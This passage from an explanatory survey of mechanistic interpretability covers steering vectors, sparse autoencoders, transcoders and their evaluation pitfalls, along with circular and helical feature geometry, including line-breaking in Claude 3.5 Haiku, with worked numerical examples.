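Patching replaces a whole activation, along with everything else it carries. A *learned-subspace intervention* replaces only the part that seems to hold the feature. In the version that Lee and colleagues set out, training finds a rotation $R$, and a fixed matrix $\Pi$ keeps a chosen number of the rotated coordinates. With $h_b$ for the activation to be changed and $h_s$ for the one that supplies the new value, both as columns,

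$$h' = R^{\top}\big[(I - \Pi)R\,h_b + \Pi R\,h_s\big]$$

Suppose the feature lies along (1, 1), the base activation $h_b$ is (3, 1) and the source activation $h_s$ is (1, 5). Then $h_b$ splits into (2, 2) along the feature and (1, −1) perpendicular to it, and $h_s$ splits into (3, 3) and (−2, 2). Adding (3, 3) from the source to (1, −1) from the base gives the new activation, (4, 2).

A search for subspaces that change the output can find one that the model doesn't normally use to carry the feature. For example, the first coordinate of an activation might vary with the feature but have no effect on later layers, while the second affects the output but is always zero in practice. Patching along (1, 1) from a source at (2, 0) into a base at (0, 0) gives (1, 1). This changes the output because the second coordinate is now 1, even though the model normally uses neither coordinate to carry the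 feature. Makelov and colleagues called results like this an "interpretability illusion" in 2023, and other researchers disputed the argument in a published reply. At the least, an intervention is weaker evidence when it pushes activations to values they never normally reach.

### When steering fails

A *steering vector* is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations to bring out a behaviour. They usually compute it from pairs of prompts, one with the behaviour and one without, by averaging the differences between their activations. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that early enthusiasm for the method has faded because its effect varies with the concept, wording, dataset and layer.

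Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs that steering would be unreliable, using 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences averaged to make the steering vector pointed in similar directions. For example, (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with each of them. But (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), which has a similarity of only 0.32 with each, so the average represents them poorly. Steering also worked better when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction, the property that *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* proposes as a predictor.

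Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. That fits the evidence, though a badly defined behaviour would produce the same scattered differences. Braun also found that steering vectors from seven styles of prompt had clearly different directions but worked about equally well. As with the truth cones, more than one direction seems able to push a model towards the same answer.

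Further training can also change the direction a probe finds. Nabi compared the small Qwen model with a copy trained further with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A probe could still separate reasoning questions from factual ones perfectly in both models, but the two models' directions for this distinction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45. Nabi didn't test steering, but adding a vector taken from the original model to the retrained one would be risky.

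Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, suggest looking at where a feature's information goes. They asked a Claude model for the color of grass and found two features that were active on the word "green" and promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The results differed because the two features fed different later features. The first was connected to features for naming colors, including one for saying "green", while the second was connected to features for writing colors as hexadecimal codes. When the question asked for green's hexadecimal code, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

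To see whether this works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features in which only one could steer the answer, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. The score is 0 if the right feature always ranks first and averages 0.5 for random guessing. With examples of the text that activates each feature, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the words each feature promotes lowered the score to 0.446, and adding the downstream connections as well lowered it to 0.355. This is a clear improvement on a small test, but still far from reliable prediction.

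## Sparse autoencoders: searching for features without labels

A probe can only find a property that a researcher has thought to look for, and nobody can list in advance everything that a large language model represents. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need such a list. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of these directions. Researchers work out what each direction stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

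### Rewriting one activation

The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength $f_i$ for every entry. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each entry's direction $d_i$ by its strength and adds up the results:

$$f_i = \operatorname{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the directions $d_i$, the encoder's vectors $w_i$ and the constants $b_i$ and $c$ to reduce a loss with two parts. This is the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Claude 3 Sonnet:

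$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of every active entry. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because the autoencoder could otherwise halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

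Suppose that activations have two dimensions, the constants are zero, and the dictionary has three entries. The activation is (2.6, 0.8).

| Entry | Direction | Encoder's dot product | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) · (2.6, 0.8) = 2 | 2 |
| California | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) · (2.6, 0.8) = 1 | 1 |
| French | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) · (2.6, 0.8) = −2.56 | 0 |

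The sum 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) is (2.6, 0.8), so the error is zero and the strengths add up to 3. But a fourth entry pointing in the direction of (2.6, 0.8) could produce the same vector with a strength of 2.72. If Californian bridges came up often, the penalty would push training towards giving them their own entry.

The penalty also makes strengths too low. If only one entry is active and its true strength is $a$, the loss is smallest at $a - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ a true strength of 2 becomes 1.95. Newer designs avoid this *shrinkage*. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest strengths and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each entry and penalise the number of active entries instead of their strengths.

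### Labelling the entries

An entry comes without a name, so researchers usually have a language model propose one. In an early example from the forum post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, the model labelled an entry as the dollar sign. In a list of prices, the entry's activation was 5.5 at the pound sign, 4.9 at the dollar sign, 3.7 at the euro sign and zero everywhere else, so "currency symbols" would have been a better label.

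To catch such mistakes, researchers test whether the label predicts new activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) had one copy of GPT-4o-mini label an entry using up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. Another copy read the label and guessed which passages activated the entry in a set of 100, half of which did. The entry's score is the share of correct guesses.

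A high score means that the label describes when the entry is active, but the model may not use that direction. To test whether it does, researchers also change the entry's strength and observe the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends checking whether removing the entry removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether the effect is limited to that concept. These checks are fairly independent of the autoencoder's training, because its loss doesn't measure how later layers use a direction.

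### From 512 neurons to Claude

Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* tested the method on artificial data with known features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) then applied it to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Individual neurons in this model were hard to interpret. One, for example, was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

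Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train models without superposition, but the models' neurons still mixed features because mixing can lower the loss. Suppose four equally common features each call for a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for feature A, the average loss is ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If it is on for both A and B, the average loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron.

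"Towards Monosemanticity" trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 dictionary entries on 8 billion activations, and found entries that were much easier to interpret than the model's neurons. It used a simple encoder partly because a more powerful search might recover features that the model itself couldn't access. The paper took no position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description.

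Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many entries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Entries | Dead | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
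| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

Entry 31,164,353 of the largest dictionary became famous as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Its strongest activations were nearly all on mentions of the bridge, with weaker ones on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 passages that activated the feature matched its label, and found the strong activations highly consistent with it. Anthropic, which develops Claude, then released a demonstration called Golden Gate Claude with this feature turned up, and the model brought the bridge into answers about unrelated subjects.

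### Dictionaries in 2025 and 2026

Researchers can now download dictionaries for several families of open models, including Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. According to *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), these typically have tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of entries, with hundreds active at a time. In one comparison by Korznikov and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary of 73,728 entries with 160 active explained 85% of the variance. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applied a related method to weights, tracking the rows of the unembedding matrix through training. Its dictionaries explained 81% to 92% of the variance with 1.2% to 2.3% of their entries active.

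Explained variance can miss reconstruction errors that affect the model's predictions. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 entries on Qwen3 models, then replaced the real activations with the reconstructions and measured how much worse the models' predictions became. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, raising the number of active entries from 80 to 160 had little effect on explained variance but generally improved the predictions.

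Long texts pose a different problem, because an autoencoder produces a new list of active entries at every token. To shorten these lists, Der, Kamath and Thompson, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026, averaged the residual stream over each turn of a conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. In one test, the assistant wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. An ordinary autoencoder's strongest entries were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest entry of the one trained on averages was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A judge model preferred the averaged entries as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time using the averaged entries, compared with 95% using ordinary entries, which often contain exact words or phrases.

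### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes the vector that comes out of a perceptron without describing how the perceptron computed it. A *transcoder* has the same two halves, but it receives the perceptron's input and learns to predict its output:

$$h^{\text{out}} \approx c + \sum_i f_i(h^{\text{in}})\, d_i$$

Each entry then works like a rule that adds a certain vector to the output when the input has a certain pattern. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) argues for preferring transcoders. In a cross-layer transcoder, an entry can add to the output of the perceptron in its own layer and in every later layer, which lets researchers trace how one feature leads to another. This takes a lot of computing time, about 3,844 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor for Gemma 2 9B, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

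Replacing all the perceptrons with transcoders produces a *replacement model*. In an 18-layer transformer, this model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts. Researchers usually address this by studying one prompt at a time, keeping the original attention patterns and normalisation factors and adding the transcoders' recorded errors back in at each layer. The two models then match exactly on that prompt, but the match isn't evidence for the explanation, because adding back every error guarantees it however bad the transcoders are. Testing the explanation requires interventions on the original model. Keeping the attention patterns fixed also leaves unexplained how the model computes them, which newer methods try to explain with features too.

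A transcoder can even predict every output correctly and still misdescribe the computation. Anthropic devoted a 2025 paper, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, to ways that transcoders go wrong, and a small invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer copies two inputs, $x$ and $y$, independently, and both are always 0 or 1 in the training data. A transcoder could learn three entries:

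| Entry | Strength | Adds to the output |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ without $y$ | ReLU($x - y$) | (1, 0) |
| $y$ without $x$ | ReLU($y - x$) | (0, 1) |
| Both | ReLU($x + y - 1$) | (1, 1) |

This is right for all four combinations of inputs. When both inputs are 1, it also has a lower penalty than the true account: 1.41 for one entry along (1, 1), compared with 2 for two separate entries. But if both inputs are 0.4, the layer's output is (0.4, 0.4) and the transcoder's is (0, 0). Testing the transcoder on inputs unlike its training data would reveal the mistake.

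### Does the method find sparse directions or assume them?

A sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions with strengths, and it returns a list of these whatever activations it receives. Its own ReLU or threshold creates the sharp line between active and inactive directions, and the residual stream has no such switch. A quantity that varies smoothly along a curve would be split across several directions, each covering a short stretch of the curve.

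The method could still provide evidence for the assumption if it worked much better on trained models than on data without sparse features, or if different autoencoders kept finding the same features. The second kind of evidence is mixed. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half of their features. Common, clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary a lot.

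Changing the size of the dictionary changes the features. In *feature splitting*, one entry in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. An entry for "bank" might split usefully into entries for investment banks and river banks, or it might split into entries for the word in particular contexts, which may not be helpful. If entries keep splitting as the dictionary grows, it is hard to say which dictionary contains the model's real units.

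In *feature absorption*, a general entry is inactive on inputs where a more specific entry also represents the general feature. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "short" has the direction (0, 1). The word "short" has both features, so its activation is (1, 1). An autoencoder can reduce its sparsity penalty on this word from 2 to 1.41 by pointing the "short" entry along (1, 1) and leaving the "starts with S" entry inactive. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the "starts with S" entry now misses a word that starts with S. The sparsity penalty has produced a wrong description even though the activations were sums of sparse directions.

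He and colleagues suggest that splitting and absorption may explain why their larger dictionary was less stable than the smaller one at recovering the model's performance from attention outputs. Shi and colleagues describe designs that must reconstruct the activation at several dictionary sizes, which helps keep the general entries from disappearing. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) is more optimistic. It assumes that activations are built from a fixed set of "atoms" and proves that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries approximately recover more and more of them, starting with the most common. A very small dictionary might waste an entry on something like "sidewalktree", while a large enough one should contain both general features and their special cases. If language models do have such atoms, splitting would be a sign of progress.

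Some ambiguities remain even with a very large dictionary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, reconstruction alone can't reliably separate them. One proposed fix is to continue training the language model together with its autoencoder, keeping the dictionary's directions close to perpendicular so that each activation has only one possible description. This should make the altered model easier to interpret, but we learn less from it about how the original model was organised.

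Another problem is that sparse autoencoders don't fully reconstruct activations. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions missed up to 35% of the variance. The missing part might contain rare features that a larger dictionary would find, or structure that no short sum of directions can describe. In replacement models, researchers add the missing part back as an error term, which keeps the arithmetic exact but doesn't show which of these it contains.

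### When the true features are known

Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data in which the assumption was true. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by combining about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder on this data, each with 3,200 entries and an average of about 20 active at a time, to match the data.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them found 3 out of 3,200, where a match meant a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK design found 99.9%, so the task was possible. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

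These results show that a dictionary can account for most of the variance even when almost all of its entries are wrong, so good reconstruction does not establish that an autoencoder has found the right features. The TopK result also suggests that the failure comes from how some autoencoders are trained, at least when features are independent and equally common.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

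Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the labels and reconstructions scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained models. But when they replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, label scores fell to near chance and the reconstructions were often far worse.

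The method therefore doesn't work on just any vectors, but the structure it finds could come from the text rather than from training. A random network still gives each token its own recognisable vector, so an entry for a single word can be perfectly accurate. Heap and colleagues distinguished trained models from random ones by measuring the range of tokens on which each entry was active. In trained models, this range was wider in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random models, entries in later layers stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They recommend comparing dictionaries with random baselines and measuring how abstract their entries are.

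Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained language model and made part of the autoencoder random. The table shows two of their tests on Gemma 2 2B, each with a different autoencoder design. The goal of the editing test is to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

| Random part of the autoencoder | Variance explained | Editing score |
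|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Directions, with limited movement in training | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions, fixed | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder vectors, fixed | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The paper concludes that its baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but the match depends mostly on the second row, whose directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting points. Such a direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to its starting point, while a random direction in this model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. These directions could therefore learn a great deal. The dictionaries with fully random parts did clearly worse on both tests, though still better than one might expect. They also came close on a third test, which looked for the single entry that best detects a concept such as sentiment.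 With so many entries to choose from, some will fit a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the usual tests, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

### Signs instead of learned directions

In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla proposes doing without a learned dictionary. On this account, the sign of each ordinary coordinate of the residual stream carries content, and its size shows only how confident the model is. A feature is a set of coordinates with a characteristic pattern of signs. For the feature "animal", for example, coordinates 47, 512 and 1,893 might be positive, and 203 and 678 negative.

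To find such a pattern, Nalagatla runs every token in the vocabulary through the model by itself and records the signs. Fifty example tokens for a category show which coordinates have an unusual sign for that category. A new token's score is the share of those coordinates that match. If $\pi_d$ is the expected sign, 1 or −1, at each coordinate $d$ in the chosen set $D$, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2|D|}\sum_{d\in D} \pi_d \operatorname{sign}(h_d)$$

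Nalagatla compared these patterns with a dictionary of 16,000 entries from Gemma Scope 2, using 175 categories and a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sign pattern | 0.952 |
| Best single dictionary entry | 0.824 |
| Best 5 entries, with a trained classifier | 0.873 |
| Best 10 entries, with a trained classifier | 0.932 |
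| Best 20 entries, with a trained classifier | 0.958 |

The comparison favoured the sign patterns, which were built from labelled examples of each category, whereas the dictionary was fixed before anyone chose the categories. Ordinary probes also tend to beat autoencoders at detecting concepts that researchers have named in advance. In addition, the test used isolated tokens, while the autoencoder had been trained on running text.

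The sign patterns do pass the test of comparison with untrained models, which autoencoder label scores often fail. In untrained copies of Qwen 3.5 4B and Gemma 3 4B, none of the 175 categories reached the detection threshold. The patterns also affect the output. Reversing a category's signs near the end of the model lowered the scores of that category's tokens by 10 to 14 points in Qwen and 19 to 24 in Gemma, while flipping the same number of random coordinates had a much smaller effect.

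However, features that are ordinary directions could produce the same results. The formula takes the dot product of a fixed vector, $\pi$, and the activation with every coordinate rounded to 1 or −1, so the method still reads a direction. Reversing the signs also reverses the activation's component along $\pi$, which would suppress a feature stored in that direction. Signs preserve angles fairly well even in coordinates that have no special meaning. For example, after a random rotation, two vectors 60 degrees apart agree on about two thirds of their signs.

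Nalagatla argues against superposition on the grounds that the signs of different coordinates are nearly independent, sharing less than 0.006 bits of information per pair on average. But the coordinates in one of the paper's toy models shared only 0.005 bits, even though the model stored 22 features in 20 dimensions. Nalagatla also calculates that 2,560 coordinates allow $3^{2560} - 1$ sign patterns, but this doesn't measure how many patterns can be present together, because a coordinate can't be both positive and negative when two features need opposite signs.

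Rotating all the activations at random before reading their signs would test the proposal better. The patterns should become much harder to detect if the ordinary coordinates are the real units. If they remain just as easy to detect, the signs are a way of reading directions with little computation. Nalagatla's controls use random weights and random sets of coordinates, which don't distinguish between these possibilities.

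## Circles, helices and curves: detailed studies of single tasks

The days of the week form a cycle, so a straight line can't keep every day next to both of its neighbours. If the line runs from Monday to Sunday, those two adjacent days are at opposite ends. Researchers studying how models handle single small tasks have found activations that lie on circles, helices and more complicated curves. A curve or surface that activations lie on is called a *feature manifold*.

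### Features that don't split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. Any two one-dimensional features can be combined into a two-dimensional one, so they needed a definition that excludes such pairs. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, as with separate directions for breeds of dog. All other features are *irreducible*.

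The coordinates of points spread around a circle of radius 1 are not independent. If the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical one must be 0, and if the horizontal coordinate is 0, the vertical one must be 1 or −1. Rotating the axes doesn't make them independent. The other condition is harder to apply to weekdays, because if each day is an exact point, a line through two of them separates those two from the other five. In practice, Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to splitting in each way.

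"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" used sparse autoencoders to search for features such as circles, on the assumption that a dictionary would cover a circle with many similar directions. It grouped GPT-2's dictionary entries by cosine similarity and scored 1,000 groups for irreducibility. The groups for weekdays, years of the twentieth century and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th, and each formed a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. These circles are evidence against the strong linear representation hypothesis, but each lies in a plane, so a linear probe can still read its two coordinates.

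### Weekdays and months

The days of the week can be numbered from Monday, $k = 0$, to Sunday, $k = 6$, and placed on a circle with day $k$ at an angle of $360k/7$ degrees. Moving forward one day is then a turn of about 51.4 degrees. Moving four days forward from Monday is a turn of about 206 degrees, which lands on Friday. Moving six days forward from Thursday takes the angle from 154 to 463 degrees. Angles repeat every 360 degrees, so this is the same as 103 degrees, or Wednesday, and returning to the start of the week needs no separate step.

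Engels and colleagues tested models on arithmetic with weekdays and months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has circular representations of weekdays and months but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so having the circles isn't enough to do the arithmetic.

To test whether the two larger models use the circle, the researchers found the activations' top five principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and fitted a circle within them. They then moved the starting day or month to another point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the results suggested that Mistral uses the angle to determine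 the day.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B reads the day from a circle but does the addition another way. To find the month six months after August, for example, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The evidence comes from patching activations between tasks. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer a month question with "February". Over 60% of the time, activations from a month question made it answer an addition problem with the month question's sum, or sometimes that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. A model that only rotated a twelve-month circle would not distinguish 3 from 15, since both are March, but patching produced different numbers for the two. The sum was also available by layer 18, while a circle for the answer appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25.

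Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's perceptron. The model also uses these neurons for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When the model gave the wrong month, patching still recovered the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of its errors come from converting the sum back to a month. Mistral may still add by rotation, but the earlier interventions don't establish that it does.

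### A ring or seven points?

A circle can represent any angle, but seven days require only seven positions on it. Engels and colleagues found that the days mostly cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. However, phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" shifted Mistral's activations towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) supports a more discrete view. It reports that activations form seven clusters but do not fill the arcs between them, and that different natural contexts shift the clusters without rotating them. Moving an activation along the ring changes the model's behaviour in steps.

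In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) moved activations from the average activation for Wednesday to the average for Thursday and found that the output probabilities changed smoothly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along activation manifolds match distances between the resulting output distributions.

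These results may conflict less than they seem to. A probability that rises from 0.1 to 0.9 within a tenth of the distance from Wednesday to Thursday looks like a step on a graph of the whole week and a slope on a close-up. Steps are also compatible with an analogue format, because the order of the days around the ring is analogue even if ordinary text uses only seven positions.

### Adding numbers on a helix

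Numbers don't repeat as weekdays do, but their last digits do. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that a number's activation is close to a combination of a straight line and four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. With one circle this would be an ordinary helix, so they call the whole shape a generalised helix:

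$$h_a \approx C\,\big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\big]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The matrix $C$ places these nine quantities in the residual stream. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles on each circle, as for 27 + 35:

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 35 | Sum of angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | Even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 2 more than a multiple of 5 |
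| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | Ends in 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 126° | 223.2° | 62 |

The circle with period 100 gives the whole answer, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error would turn 62 into 61 or 63. On the circle with period 10 they are 36 degrees apart, which makes the last digit much more reliable.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this method the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the last token, perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. To test the fit, they replaced GPT-J's activation for one number with the fitted vector for another, and measured how much this raised the score of the new correct answer:

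| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix keeps more of the useful information than the same number of principal components, even though those capture the most variance. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it can fit anything. On the last three tasks, the helix does worse than the principal components, which suggests that the activations hold other useful information about numbers.

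### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), the most complete study of this kind, follows a single task through much of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The task is to continue text with a fixed line width, as in old emails and source code. The model has to predict a newline when the next word won't fit. It receives only token numbers, which don't give the lengths of the words, so it can't see the edge of the page as a person can.

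In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, the line limit is 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. A space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, a space and "tin" would bring the line to only 46, so the word would fit.

**Counting characters.** A token's embedding carries information about its length. The average embeddings for lengths of 1 to 14 characters form a roughly circular pattern, with an oscillating third component. Five attention heads in the first layer do most of the counting. One of them attends to the previous newline for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over the last four to eight tokens. Since a token averages about four characters, the head first writes a vector that stands for about 4 × 4 = 16 characters. Once the newline is out of its range,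 at least 12 tokens have passed, and the head writes a vector for about 48 characters. It also adjusts for tokens longer or shorter than average.

Each head's output moves along a nearly straight line, but the heads respond at different points in the line of text, so their sum bends. For example, if one head's output moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) over the first 40 characters and another's moves from (0, 0) to (0, 1) over the next 40, the sum moves right and then up. Together the five heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Heads in the second layer refine the estimate, and 11 heads from the two layers reach 0.97.

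Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150. The averages follow a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a probe's accuracy alone does not show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

A straight line would be a poor choice, because 150 clearly separated positions would need very long vectors, and normalisation would remove most of the differences in length. Using 150 perpendicular directions would take up too much of the residual stream. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart with shorter vectors than the line and fewer dimensions than the perpendicular directions.

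The bending has a side effect, which a simpler curve in four dimensions also shows:

$$v(\varphi) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(\cos\varphi,\ \sin\varphi,\ \cos 2\varphi,\ \sin 2\varphi), \qquad v(\varphi)\cdot v(\varphi+\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\cos\delta + \cos 2\delta)$$

The similarity of two points is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are 60 degrees apart and −0.5 at 90 degrees, but it rises back to 0 at 180 degrees. The similarity between Haiku's count vectors falls and rises in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern *ringing* and show that it arises when many points that should resemble only their neighbours have to fit into a few dimensions.

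**Comparing the count with the width.** Newline tokens carry a second curve, which represents the width of the line that just ended. *Boundary heads* compare the count at the current token with the width at an earlier newline. Their query and key matrices twist one curve relative to the other, so each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The heads therefore attend to the newline most strongly when the line is nearly full.

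In the four-dimensional example, one matrix can do this for every width. It turns the first two coordinates by an angle $\varepsilon$ and the last two by $2\varepsilon$, which changes $v(\varphi)$ into $v(\varphi + \varepsilon)$ and so moves every point along the curve by the same amount. If the model stored the count and the width as single numbers, the comparison would multiply them. A count of 42 and a width of 50 would give 2,100, while a count of 60 and a width of 80 would give 4,800, although the second line has more room left.

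This meets Shea's requirement for a structural representation unusually well, because the offset between two positions on the curves represents the space left on the line, and the attention head uses that relation in its computation.

A single boundary head does not measure the number of characters left precisely enough. One of them, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17. The model adds the outputs of three such heads with different offsets, and the sum follows a curve in two dimensions that separates all the counts.

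About 90% of the way through its layers, the model represents the space left on the line and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular directions. In a simplified version with one coordinate for each, the dot product with (−1, 1) subtracts the space from the length, and the model should break the line if the result is positive. With 8 characters left, "aluminum" and the space before it take 9, so (8, 9) gives 1 and the model should break the line. "Tin" and its space take 4, so (8, 4) gives −4 and the model should stay on the same line.

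The comparison that needed a twist in an earlier layer is now a linear decision. On real text, a plane in three dimensions separates newlines from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gurnee and colleagues think words made of several tokens need a further mechanism.

### Interventions and "visual illusions"

Removing the six dimensions that hold the count greatly worsened Haiku's predictions only where the next token was a newline. The researchers then edited the count in the aluminum example by subtracting the average vector for the true count and adding the average vector for a different count. Editing only those six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Removing or editing the two dimensions that hold the space left had similar effects.

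Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to find inputs that would fool the model. In records of changes to code, the string "@@" can mark a point from which to start counting, and some of the counting heads attend to it instead of the previous newline. Inserting it into the aluminum example diverted those heads and disrupted the newline prediction, which had a probability of 0.79 without the string. They call such cases "visual illusions".

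Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried left the newline as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it mostly looked like code, such as ">>" and "}}". Strings that diverted more attention also tended to change the newline's probability more. This strongly supports the account, because an explanation invented after the fact would be unlikely to help researchers find a new mistake that the model makes.

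### Ten features or one curve

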